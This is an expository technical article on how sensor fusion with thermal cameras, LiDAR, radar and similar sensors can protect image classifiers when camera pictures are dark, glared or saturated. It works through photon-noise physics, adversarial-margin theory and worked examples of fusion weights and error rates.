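# Sensor fusion as a defence for classifiers when camera images are dark, glaring or saturated

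## What a camera loses in darkness, glare and saturation, and what other sensors measure

Sensor fusion combines readings from two or more sensors into one judgement about a scene. A car with automated driving functions may carry cameras, a laser scanner and radar, and its software must use all of them to decide whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian, a bin or a shadow. Cameras are very useful for this because they record colour, lettering and fine outlines. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) describes the camera as the one irreplaceable component in automated driving, and also one of the most vulnerable in bad weather.

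A camera records less of the scene on an unlit road, or when facing a low sun or an oncoming headlight, than it does in normal daylight. A small disturbance, natural or deliberate, can then change the classifier's output. A second sensor that works on different physics may still record what the camera missed. How much this helps depends on what information the camera lost, which differs between darkness, glare and saturation.

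### Classifiers, attacks and scores

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. An object detector classifies each object in an image and also locates it, usually by drawing a box around it. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, each assigned to a class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the assigned class changes, and an image's margin is its distance from that boundary. Lost contrast tends to shorten the margin, so a smaller change to the image can change the classifier's answer.

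Corruptions such as noise, blur and fog degrade the input but aren't tuned to cause an error, whereas an adversarial perturbation is chosen because it causes one. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes changes to images too small for a person to notice and physical changes, such as black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know that much, and researchers assume it mainly to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model and can at most submit inputs and watch the outputs. Even so, NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker's knowledge falls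 between these extremes.

A single-sensor attack on a system with several sensors alters the data from only one of them, while a joint attack alters the data from two or more at once. NIST cites work in which models with several kinds of input resist attacks somewhat better, and other work in which an attack on all the inputs at once succeeds. It lists as an open question whether using several kinds of input makes models more resistant.

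Researchers score detectors mostly by mean average precision (mAP). Suppose a scene contains ten pedestrians and a detector returns eight boxes, six of them correct. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the real pedestrians that it found, is 6/10, or 60%. If the detector also reports boxes with lower confidence, recall goes up and precision usually goes down. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for that class, and the mean over all classes is the mAP.

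Benchmarks use different criteria for a correct detection, so an mAP of 60% on nuScenes is not comparable with one of 60% on MS-COCO. MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs, uses overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the area they cover together. *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) explains that MS-COCO's main score averages over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. The driving dataset introduced in *nuScenes* (2019) instead counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that distance is used because sparse laser points often cannot support an exact estimate of an object's extent. nuScenes also has a combined score, NDS, in which mAP has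 half the weight and errors in position, size, velocity and other properties have the rest.

### Darkness

Photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average during an exposure, the count in any single exposure varies around N with a standard deviation of √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N = √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a ratio of 100 and an uncertainty of about 1%, while one that collects 25 has a ratio of 5 and an uncertainty of 20%. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) derives this limit on the signal-to-noise ratio for car cameras. As *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) points out, cooling the sensor or improving its electronics reduces other kinds of noise but does not reduce this one, because it comes from the light itself.

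A classifier depends more on differences in brightness between neighbouring parts of the picture than on brightness itself, and darkness hides small differences first. In good light, a coat that is 10% brighter than the wall behind it might yield 11,000 photons per pixel and the wall 10,000, a difference of 1,000 against noise of about 100. On a dark street the figures might be 27.5 and 25, and the difference of 2.5 would be too small to see in any single pixel against noise of about 5.

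Reading out a pixel also adds random error, called read noise. If its standard deviation is σ electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio becomes N/√(N + σ²). *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) puts σ above 2 for a high-end camera of its day. With σ = 2, the ratio barely changes for the pixel with 10,000 photons, but it drops from 5 to 4.6 for the pixel with 25 and from 1 to 0.45 for a pixel with a single photon. Better sensors can avoid that last loss, and the paper studies a type designed to do so by counting individual photons. But *Dynamic Low-light Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) shows that even an ideal sensor with no read noise gives a grainy picture at such light levels.

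The other remedies all have drawbacks. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. Averaging a block of 100 pixels improves the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold but removes detail finer than the block, which may be the detail needed to tell a cyclist from a signpost.

### Glare

Glare adds light to the image that does not come from the object being photographed. Some light from a bright source scatters inside the lens and spreads over the picture as a pale haze, called veiling glare. *Toward Flare-Free Images* (2023) describes it as a foggy region around the source with reduced local contrast. *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) notes that a source outside the picture but close to the field of view can also produce flare.

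One common measure of contrast divides the difference between two brightnesses by their sum. If an object's pixels receive 100 units of light and the background's receive 50, the contrast is 50/150, or 33%. If veiling glare adds 1,000 units to both, the brightnesses become 1,100 and 1,050, and the contrast falls to 50/2,150, or 2.3%.

The difference is still 50 units, and software can make the picture look much better by subtracting the veil's average brightness. But the veil also consists of photons, and subtraction doesn't remove their noise. If the units are photons, the noise on the object's pixels was √100 = 10 without the veil, so the difference of 50 was five times the noise. With the veil, the noise is √1,100, or about 33, so the difference is only 1.5 times the noise.

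It is better to stop stray light before it reaches the sensor. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), which deals with spacecraft cameras, lists lens hoods, baffles and anti-reflective coatings as ways to do this. These reduce the glare but do not eliminate it.

### Saturation

A pixel can hold only a limited charge, and its brightness value has a maximum, 255 on the common 8-bit scale. Two surfaces that would have measured 300 and 900 both come out as 255. Glare leaves the difference between object and background in the data, though obscured by noise, but saturation removes it. Saturation also removes the noise, so the white patch looks clean despite the lost detail.

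Glare often causes saturation. If the pixels in the previous example could record at most 1,000 units, the veil alone would saturate them, and the object and background would appear the same white.

The camera can avoid clipping with a shorter exposure or a lower gain (the amplification of the signal before it becomes a number), but it then loses detail in the dark parts of the scene. A driver's view at the mouth of a tunnel contains both very bright and very dark areas, so a single setting loses detail in one of them. *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* (2025) proposes different gains for different parts of the frame, high in the shadows to suppress read noise and low in the highlights to prevent clipping. High-dynamic-range cameras, which record a wider span of brightness, have a similar purpose, and Zhang and colleagues report that they largely mitigate the loss of visibility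 at tunnel entrances and exits. Both designs act while the camera is taking the picture.

### What software cannot put back

Once the camera has taken the picture, a theorem from information theory limits what can follow. Write y for the true class of the object, x for the recorded image and z for anything that software computes from x, such as a brightened or denoised version. The data-processing inequality then reads

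I(x; y) ≥ I(z; y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The processed image cannot contain more about the object's class than the recorded one. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching statement about errors for two classes: the best possible classifier on z makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier on x. The intuition is short. Any rule that works on z also works on x, because one can compute z first and then apply the rule.

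Denoising often helps in practice, though, because nobody has the best possible classifier. For a simple model with two classes in many dimensions and equal numbers of training examples, Turgeman and Tirer prove that some processing step lowers the error rate for any finite training set. They also trained a standard image classifier on noisy photographs and found that it made fewer errors with a denoising network in front. The benefit shrank as the number of labelled examples became large. The denoiser had learned what photographs tend to look like from 15,000 clean images, which was more than a classifier with few examples had learned.

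Prior knowledge of this kind improves a guess without adding information about the scene. A network that restores night pictures may fill a black patch of road with plain asphalt, since that is what most such patches contain. The guess will be right nearly every time, but it will be wrong when the patch contains a pedestrian in dark clothes.

*CLEAR-IR* (Shankar, Gonczy and colleagues, 2025) tested brightened colour images and near-infrared images in dark indoor scenes. A standard detector found at most one object in the colour images after any of five brightening methods. The near-infrared camera had its own emitter, and a trained network removed the emitter's dot pattern from the images. In those images the detector found all 11 objects, though it mislabelled two. Some signal evidently survived in the brightened colour images, probably where contrast was strongest, because software could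 still find between three and six of six printed black-and-white markers. The paper's explanation that brightening failed because the signal was physically absent therefore seems too absolute. The test is small, but its results are consistent with calculations of photon noise.

### What the other sensors measure

The inequality applies to anything software computes from the picture. A second sensor takes its own measurement of the scene, so it can supply what the camera missed if its method of sensing still works in the same conditions.

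A thermal camera records heat radiation. Ghiass, Arandjelović and colleagues (2014), in *Infrared Face Recognition*, explain that the human body emits most of its heat at wavelengths of 8 to 15 micrometres, so the camera works in complete darkness without a lamp. Smoke and dust also interfere with this radiation less than with visible light. However, the camera's contrast depends on temperature, so a person can be hard to distinguish from a wall at skin temperature. Glass blocks most of these wavelengths, so the camera cannot be used behind a windscreen. It is also unsuitable for reading road signs, because the paint and metal have nearly the same temperature.

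Near-infrared light, at 0.75 to 1.4 micrometres, lies just beyond the visible range. Bodies emit almost none of it, so an active near-infrared camera uses its own lamp. The lamp's light weakens with distance and can saturate the picture close by, and sunlight adds background light at the same wavelengths. A gated camera refines this design by sending out a pulse and opening its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns, which keeps out most of the light scattered back by nearby fog. *Robustness Against Unknown Noise for Raw Data Fusing Neural Networks*, by Bijelic, Muench and colleagues, includes a pair of pictures from a fog chamber in which pedestrians stand out in the gated image and are barely visible in the ordinary one.

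LiDAR sends out laser pulses, times their echoes and builds a three-dimensional point cloud. It supplies its own light, so it works equally well at night, but fog shortens its range. Zhang and colleagues report a test in artificial fog with a visibility of 17 metres, where the LiDAR detected a person only at 13 metres, with very few points to recognise them by. When visibility was 162 metres, it detected a person at 47 metres.

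Radar does the same with radio waves and measures distance, direction and speed. Water weakens its signal much less: Zhang and colleagues give a loss of about 10 decibels per kilometre for a 77 GHz car radar in heavy rain, compared with about 35 for a common LiDAR in similarly poor visibility. The signal travels 200 metres to reach an object 100 metres away and return, so on those figures the radar keeps about 63% of its signal and the LiDAR about 20%.

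An event camera has an ordinary lens, but each pixel on its chip sends a signal, called an event, only when the brightness at its position changes by a set proportion. The camera therefore handles a far wider range of brightness than a normal one and reacts very fast. It still depends on light from the scene, and a motionless object in steady light produces hardly any events.

The numbers in the table are ratings by Zhang and colleagues. On their scale, 0 means negligible, 3 means errors up to 30% of the time, 4 means errors 30 to 50% of the time, and 5 means outright failure or false detection. "Fog" means visibility under 500 metres, with ratings for dense mist (under 100 metres) in brackets. The entries for darkness and event cameras are based on how the devices work and have no rating.

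| Sensor | Darkness | Direct sun | Fog (dense mist) | Heat | Failures it shares with an ordinary camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Photon noise dominates | 5 | 4 (5) | Operates up to 40 °C | |
| Thermal camera | No effect | 4 | 1 (3) | Up to 60 °C; warm surroundings hide warm bodies | Heavy rain, dirt on the window |
| Gated near-infrared camera | Works within reach of its lamp | 4 | 1 (2) | Up to 65 °C | Sunlight, saturation, dirt |
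| LiDAR | No effect | 2 | 4 (5) | Up to 60 °C | Fog, heavy rain, dirt |
| Radar | No effect | 0 | 0 (2) | Up to 125 °C | Few; slight effects from dense mist and dirt |
| Event camera | Too few photons, as in any camera | Wide brightness range, but stray light still enters the lens | Scattering, as in any camera | No rating | Darkness, fog, stray light, dirt |

These are a survey's summary judgements and deserve some caution. The 4 for thermal cameras in strong light seems inconsistent with the findings of Ghiass and colleagues that sunlight disturbs the shorter infrared bands and surrounding temperature disturbs the thermal ones. Zhang and colleagues count everything from 2 micrometres upward as thermal, including part of a band that sunlight does affect, which may explain some of the disagreement.

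The last column matters more for fusion than any single rating. LiDAR complements a camera well at night or against a low sun, but poorly in fog, where droplets scatter both laser and visible light. Radar shares the fewest failures with the camera, but its coarse resolution reveals little about an object's shape and size. It may detect something moving 60 metres ahead without showing whether it is a cyclist or a deer.

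### Where the readings meet

Suppose an ordinary camera and a thermal camera both face a pedestrian on an unlit road. In early fusion, the software aligns the two raw images and stacks them, so that each pixel has four numbers (red, green, blue and heat), and one network processes the stack. In mid-level fusion, separate network layers turn each image into features, which are numbers that represent edges, shapes and parts. The software joins the two sets of features, and further layers classify the combined set. In late fusion, each sensor has a complete classifier, and the software combines only their near-final outputs.

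Suppose that in late fusion the ordinary camera's classifier gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.2 and the thermal camera's classifier gives it 0.9. The plain average is 0.55, barely above a threshold of 0.5. With reliability weighting, each sensor's influence depends on an estimate of its current quality. If the darkened camera gets a weight of 0.1 and the thermal camera 0.9, the combined score is 0.83.

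The drawback of combining the classifiers' outputs is that each classifier has already discarded most of its data. An outline too faint for either classifier alone might be enough when both images are combined, and early or mid-level fusion can use it. But fusing the data earlier can also spread noise from one sensor. Bijelic and colleagues point out that a feature-level network has no built-in mechanism to stop noise in one channel from corrupting the whole result, even when the other channel supplies good data. When they gave such a network a clear view of an object in one channel and a view ruined by unfamiliar noise in the other, it often classified the object as "background".

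## The theory of why a weak image leaves a decision easy to overturn

A classifier's decision about a camera image can be fragile before anyone attacks it, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a classifier must tell pedestrians from bins and reduces each picture to a single score. Pedestrians average +2 and bins −2, and noise scatters individual scores around these averages in a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If pedestrians and bins are equally common, the most accurate rule is to answer "pedestrian" whenever the score is above 0.

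The separation, d′, is the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations of the noise, and in this daylight example it is 4. A pedestrian's picture is misclassified when noise lowers its score by more than 2, taking it below the boundary at 0, which happens 2.3% of the time. In general the error rate is Φ(−d′/2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. A disturbance must shift an average picture's score by 2.0 to move it across the boundary.

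On a dark street the averages might be only 1 apart, at +0.5 and −0.5, with the same noise. The error rate is then Φ(−0.5), or 30.9%, even without an attacker. An attacker needs a shift of only 0.5 to overturn the decision, a quarter of the shift needed in the previous example.

### Lost contrast and added noise

The separation also falls to 1 if the averages stay at +2 and −2 and the noise rises to 4. The error rate is again 30.9%, but the average picture is still 2.0 from the boundary. The extra noise has scattered the pictures, so that many land close to the boundary and many others beyond it. The difference matters once somebody shifts every picture towards the wrong class:

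| Condition | Distance between averages | Noise | Errors with no shift | Errors after a shift of 0.5 | Errors after a shift of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 4 | 1 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 50% |
| Lost contrast | 1 | 1 | 30.9% | 50% | 93.3% |
| Added noise | 4 | 4 | 30.9% | 35.4% | 50% |

A shift of 0.5 makes the classifier no better than chance when the image has lost contrast. If the image has added noise instead, the same shift lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, about as much as in daylight.

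Veiling glare mostly adds noise. Darkness is harder to classify because it reduces both the noise and the difference between surfaces. For the coat and the wall, it cut the difference from 1,000 photons to 2.5 and the noise from 100 to 5. If the camera amplifies the dark picture 400 times, the difference is 1,000 again, but the noise is 2,000. Someone who changes the light in the scene can therefore overturn the decision with about one photon per pixel, while someone who edits the amplified file must overcome the same margin as in daylight, with twenty times the noise. Saturation removes contrast completely, since both surfaces get the same value and the margin between them is zero.

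Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a general version of the lost-contrast result for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the pixel values with a threshold. For two equally common classes and a threshold of zero,

average margin ≤ ½ × (distance between class averages) + 2MR

where R is the error rate and M is the largest distance of any image from the origin. If the class averages lie close together, a linear classifier with few errors must have a small average margin, however anyone trains it.

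A more flexible classifier's decisions can be harder to overturn if the image contains a feature that separates the classes more clearly. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, where the images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can label every image correctly only by adding up the brightness, so a tiny change in brightness overturns its decision. For four-pixel images, they built a quadratic classifier that responds to the direction of the line. Overturning its decision takes a change of about 0.71, compared with 0.1 for the linear classifier at the brightness difference they chose. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, later connected the margins of deep networks to the features in their data and found that networks tend to ignore features that do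 not help separate the classes. A flexible classifier can lose its advantage in a dark image if the outline has disappeared and only a faint difference in brightness remains.

### Why noise and attacks differ so much

A real classifier combines thousands of pixels. Suppose that in poor light each of 10,000 pixels separates the classes by only 0.04 of its noise. When the classifier adds up the pixels, the differences total 400, while the noise partly cancels and grows only to √10,000 = 100. The separation is therefore 4 times the noise, and the error rate is 2.3%, as in daylight. But an attacker can move the average picture over the boundary by shifting each pixel by only 0.02 of its noise, provided that all the shifts push the sum the same way, because small shifts add up just as small differences do.

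Random changes of that size mostly cancel. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the random noise needed to change a linear classifier's answer is larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor that grows with √n, where n is the number of pixel values. In their tests on handwritten fours and fives, a linear classifier withstood random noise of length 0.97 on average, but a chosen change of length 0.08 was enough to flip its answer.

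Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned this geometry into a formula for the distance to the nearest error. Take an image that the classifier gets right, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier then gets wrong. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, at some distance d from the original image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. A copy goes wrong when this part exceeds d, so

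μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, which is negative when μ is below one half. For the pedestrian and the bin, the formula gives the margins already found: 2.0 in daylight, 0.5 with lost contrast, and 2.0 with added noise, where σ is 4. The lost-contrast and added-noise cases have the same error rate, so calculating a margin from an error rate also requires knowing the size of the noise.

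Ford and colleagues work through a case with noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of μ = 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. A 32 × 32 image in three colours has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original. Random noise that moves the image by 5.54 therefore causes an error only one time in a hundred, while an attacker can cause one by moving the image less than a twentieth as far. Spread evenly over all the values, a change of 0.23 shifts each by about one step on the 8-bit brightness scale.

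### The isoperimetric bound

A theorem about Gaussian distributions limits how far a neural network can keep errors away by curving its decision boundary. Of all regions with the same probability under Gaussian noise, the one with the fewest points near it is everything on one side of a flat boundary, much as a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with the same area.

Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ again be the probability that a noisy copy lands in E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality reads

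P(a noisy copy lies within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

If ε is the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error, the left side is one half, so the expression inside the outer Φ is at most 0 and ε is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The linear formula is therefore an upper limit for any classifier. With σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.23 at an error rate of 1%, 0.13 at 10% and 0.05 at 31%. At a fixed noise level, the limit rises only if the classifier makes fewer errors in the noise.

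The bound concerns distances from the noisy copies, whereas the linear formula starts from the clean original. The bound is arguably more useful for a camera at night, because the picture that arrives is already noisy and no clean one exists. The numbers would apply only roughly, because photon noise is stronger in bright pixels than in dark ones and is not Gaussian at very low photon counts.

### How well real networks fit

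Ford and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the σ that gave a 1% error rate and used a gradient-based search to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. On noisy images, all five networks compared came close to the isoperimetric limit.

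The formula fitted single images less well. For one CIFAR-10 picture, it gave a distance of 0.081, while the search found an error at 0.159. For an ImageNet picture, the formula gave 0.246 for one wrong class, and the search found that class at 0.189. A search that could end in any wrong class found an error only 0.024 away. Since such searches can miss the nearest error, the true distances may be shorter.

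Adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked images, produced the largest departures from the formula. On CIFAR-10 it pushed errors further away than the formula predicted. On handwritten digits the connection disappeared altogether. The digit network had apparently learned to turn each pixel fully black or white, which cancels small changes. It resisted small attacks, but it read 78% of the digits correctly in Gaussian noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary network.

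Two other papers support the connection between noise and distance. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) had already derived bounds for classifiers with gently curved boundaries and reported that these bounds gave accurate estimates for deep networks. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proved a similar limit for artificial data on a sphere, and its trained networks came close to the best possible distances for their error rates.

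Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, accept much of this geometry but are less reassuring about noise, which Ford and colleagues recommend as an easy check on a defence. Sutton and colleagues prove that, near a flat boundary, the chance of finding an error with random changes of a given length shrinks exponentially as the number of pixel values grows, so good performance in noise proves little. By the linear formula, ruling out an error within a distance of 0.5 using noise with σ = 0.1 would require an error rate below about one in 3.5 million.

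Sutton and colleagues found that random noise often fails to reveal an image's vulnerability to small attacks. They trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and small attacks worked on about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. Changes up to five times as long as the smallest attack flipped 2.6% of these images, and changes up to ten times as long flipped 41%. The linear formula implies that noise must be about 17 times as long as the smallest attack to flip one copy in 2,000. The measured ratio is lower, but well within a factor of two for many images, and an attack search that overestimates the length of the smallest attack would lower it. The two studies disagree more about remedies. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moderately improved resistance to attacks, whereas Sutton and colleagues found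 little gain and a large loss of accuracy.

Sutton and colleagues constructed a theoretical case in which the typical margin shrinks towards zero as the number of pixel values grows. Random changes then keep flipping the classifier's answers at a steady rate, so the gap between noise and attacks disappears. Images taken in near-total darkness approach this condition, so ordinary noise overturns the classifier's answers and an attack can do little more.

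Errors on noisy inputs probably do not explain all adversarial examples. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that even a classifier with no ordinary test errors can have adversarial examples, because the classes lie close together. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes much of the problem to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Changing the overlap changed the robustness of toy models. The overlap could not be manipulated directly in realistic models, and the paper acknowledges that other causes may contribute.

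*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers evidence that corruptions and attacks expose different weaknesses. As the experimenters narrowed an internal layer of an image classifier, its accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77% to 50%, in step with its accuracy on clean ones. Its accuracy under attack was low throughout, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because that accuracy had little room to fall. Researchers also have no settled explanation of why corruptions cause errors. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists explanations based on texture, on fine and coarse detail, and on the thickness of the decision boundary, and notes that several assumptions about texture and similar biases failed in large evaluations.

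### Missing information and unfamiliar images

A dark image may lack the information that separates the classes, or it may contain that information in a form that was absent from the classifier's training data. Training can help only in the second case.

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given kind of data. It comes from overlap between classes. If some pedestrians and some bins produce the same picture, any answer to that picture will sometimes be wrong. The 2.3% and 30.9% in the two-class example are Bayes errors. Software cannot lower them, but a measurement from a second sensor could. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, name the information lost when a camera takes a picture as one source of this uncertainty. They also show that demanding robustness raises the minimum error,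 because requiring the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of each image in effect blurs the classes into each other. They estimate that accuracy with a mathematical guarantee of robustness cannot exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10, where the best method up to 2023 had reached 62.84%.

*Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (2025) gives a small, exact example of missing information. An instrument measures one quantity three times and another twice, and an attacker can falsify one of the five readings. The quantity measured three times can be recovered by taking the majority value. If the two readings of the other quantity disagree, nothing in the data shows which one is false.

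An image can be unfamiliar to a classifier without having lost any information. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that a reversible change to the images leaves the Bayes error unchanged, since a classifier can undo the change and apply its old rule. Halving every pixel value, with no added noise or rounding, is such a change. They darkened and brightened CIFAR-10 images by raising each pixel value to a fixed power, then trained new networks on the results. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but accuracy under attack after adversarial training varied widely.

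A picture can keep all its information and still become easier to attack. In an artificial example from the same paper, the class depends on whether one pixel value is above one half. An attacker who may change every value by up to 8/255 can change the class of only the 6% of images whose deciding value is close enough to one half. A reversible rearrangement of the data can make the class depend on the average of all the values instead. With 3,072 values, the attacker can then change the class of at least 92% of the images, according to the paper's formula.

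Real pictures in poor light usually suffer from both problems, and test scores do not separate them cleanly. Ford and colleagues trained and tested each CIFAR-10 network at a single noise level, so the noise was familiar. Accuracy was 94.8% at σ = 0.025, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. Missing information may not explain the whole loss. The network at 0.15 scored 99.9% on its own noisy training images, which suggests that it had partly memorised them, and more training data might have recovered some of the loss.

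In one case, unfamiliarity was almost the only cause of errors. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images classified 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% after JPEG compression, although a person can barely see the difference between the two versions.

Training a classifier on one kind of weak image can make it less accurate on another. On the most severe low-contrast version of CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scored 85.7%, an adversarially trained one 55.3%, and one trained with moderate noise 19.4%. Severe artificial fog produced the same ranking. A plausible reason is that a network trained on noise learns to ignore faint differences, which are all that a low-contrast image has. Modas similarly notes that training on images rotated by up to 10° may not prepare a classifier for larger rotations. Dark images added to a training set therefore have to reproduce the noise of the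 darkness they represent as well as its low contrast.

### Whether noise and clipping can stop an attacker

Poor light also degrades whatever the attacker puts in front of the camera. If a wall is already so bright that it saturates the pixels, a pattern projected onto it leaves no trace in the image. Noise also reduces an attack's effect. In the table above, a shift of 2.0 adds 48 percentage points of error in daylight but only 19 with added noise. The increase is smaller mainly because the noisy classifier already gets 30.9% of its answers wrong without an attack.

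The experiment that seems to favour clipping most is also by Ding and colleagues. They "saturated" CIFAR-10 images to various degrees and adversarially trained new networks on them. At a moderately strong setting, accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. At much stronger settings, accuracy on clean images dropped as well, probably because the images had lost information.

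Their saturation operation differs from overexposure in a camera. It pushes values above one half towards white and values below one half towards black, so at that setting 0.6 becomes about 0.91 and 0.4 becomes about 0.09. This stretches the contrast between mid-tones, whereas an overexposed sensor merges different bright tones into one. The attack also came after the saturation, so the saturation could not erase the attacker's changes. Ding and colleagues tested whether the networks benefited because a pixel at its limit can move in only one direction, and found evidence against this. Greater distances between the classes went with greater robustness, but some sets of digits with equal distances still differed in robustness. The distance between classes evidently does not fully explain robustness in real networks, so the two-class example is only a rough guide to them.

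Software meant to remove an attack from an image has a poor record. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences, including coarser brightness steps and JPEG compression, and found that none made classifiers more robust to Gaussian noise. Earlier work had shown that these defences hid the gradients that standard attacks follow but left the nearby errors in place. Sensor saturation permanently destroys an attack pattern, but only in the saturated pixels and only if the pattern was in the scene. An attacker can use another part of the picture, or alter the digital image after the camera has recorded it.

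## The theory of what a second sensor adds

A second sensor may supply some of what a dark or saturated picture lacks, and adding it cannot reduce the information available about the object's class. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, express this with mutual information:

I(y; x₁, x₂) ≥ I(y; x₁)

where y is the class and x₁ and x₂ are the readings of the two sensors. The reason is simple: anyone who has both readings can ignore x₂ and decide from x₁ alone.

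Adding a sensor therefore never increases the error rate of the best possible classifier. A real classifier, though, learns its weights in training and may keep using them after the light changes. It can then rely so heavily on a failing sensor that it makes more errors than a classifier using only one of the sensors would.

### A thermal camera beside a dark one

On the dark street in the earlier example, the camera's scores average +0.5 for pedestrians and −0.5 for bins, with noise of 1. Its separation is 1 and its error rate is 30.9%. A thermal camera added to the system has averages of +1.25 and −1.25 with the same noise. Its separation is 2.5, and its error rate on its own is 10.6%.

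A linear fused classifier adds up the weighted readings and answers "pedestrian" if the sum is above 0. If the noise in one sensor is independent of the noise in the other, the best weight for each is the difference between its class averages divided by the variance of its noise. That gives 1 for the dark camera and 2.5 for the thermal camera. The class averages of the sum then lie 1 × 1 + 2.5 × 2.5 = 7.25 apart, the noise in the sum is √(1² + 2.5²) = 2.69, and the separation is 7.25/2.69 = 2.69. In general, the squares of the separations add:

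d′² = d′₁² + d′₂²

The error rate falls to 8.9%, which is much lower than with the dark camera alone but only slightly lower than with the thermal camera alone, so nearly all the benefit comes from having a sensor that still works. On a warm night, the thermal camera's separation might also fall to 1. The combined separation would then be only 1.41, and the error rate would be 24.0%.

### Noise that the sensors share

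Noise in the two sensors can be correlated, even though photon noise in the camera is independent of electronic noise in a thermal detector. In this example, "noise" means everything that scatters the scores within a class, including differences between pedestrians. A thick dark coat makes its wearer appear dim in the camera image and cool in the thermal image. Rain on both lenses can degrade both readings at once.

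If ρ is the correlation between the two sensors' noise, the best separation becomes

d′² = (d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.4, this gives (1 + 6.25 − 2)/0.84 = 6.25, so d′ is 2.5. The thermal camera alone already had a separation of 2.5, so the ordinary camera adds nothing.

The camera separates the classes to some degree when used alone, but once the thermal reading is known, the camera reading has the same distribution for both classes. Among pedestrians with thermal reading t, the camera reading averages 0.5 + 0.4 × (t − 1.25), which is 0.4t. Among bins with the same thermal reading, it averages −0.5 + 0.4 × (t + 1.25), which is also 0.4t. The two sides of Kim and Ghosh's inequality are equal in this case.

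If a classifier treats the noise as independent and keeps the weights 1 and 2.5 when the correlation is 0.4, its error rate is 11.7%, which is higher than the thermal camera's 10.6%.

Shared noise can sometimes reduce errors. At a correlation of 0.8, the best separation is 3.0 and the error rate is 6.7%, lower than with independent noise. The camera's weight is then negative, because its reading is mostly a measure of the noise it shares with the thermal reading, and the classifier can subtract that noise. This only works if the correlation is known accurately, and it would probably be hard to rely on in a car, because the correlation changes with the weather and with people's clothes.

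### Weights left over from daylight

In daylight the camera's separation is 4, so the best weights are 4 for the camera and 2.5 for the thermal camera. The fused classifier then has an error rate of 0.9%, compared with 2.3% for the camera alone. If it keeps those weights after dark, when the camera's separation is 1, the class averages of the weighted sum are 4 × 1 + 2.5 × 2.5 = 10.25 apart and the sum's noise is √(4² + 2.5²) = 4.72. The fused separation is therefore 2.17 and the error rate is 13.9%. Switching the camera off would lower the error rate to 10.6%.

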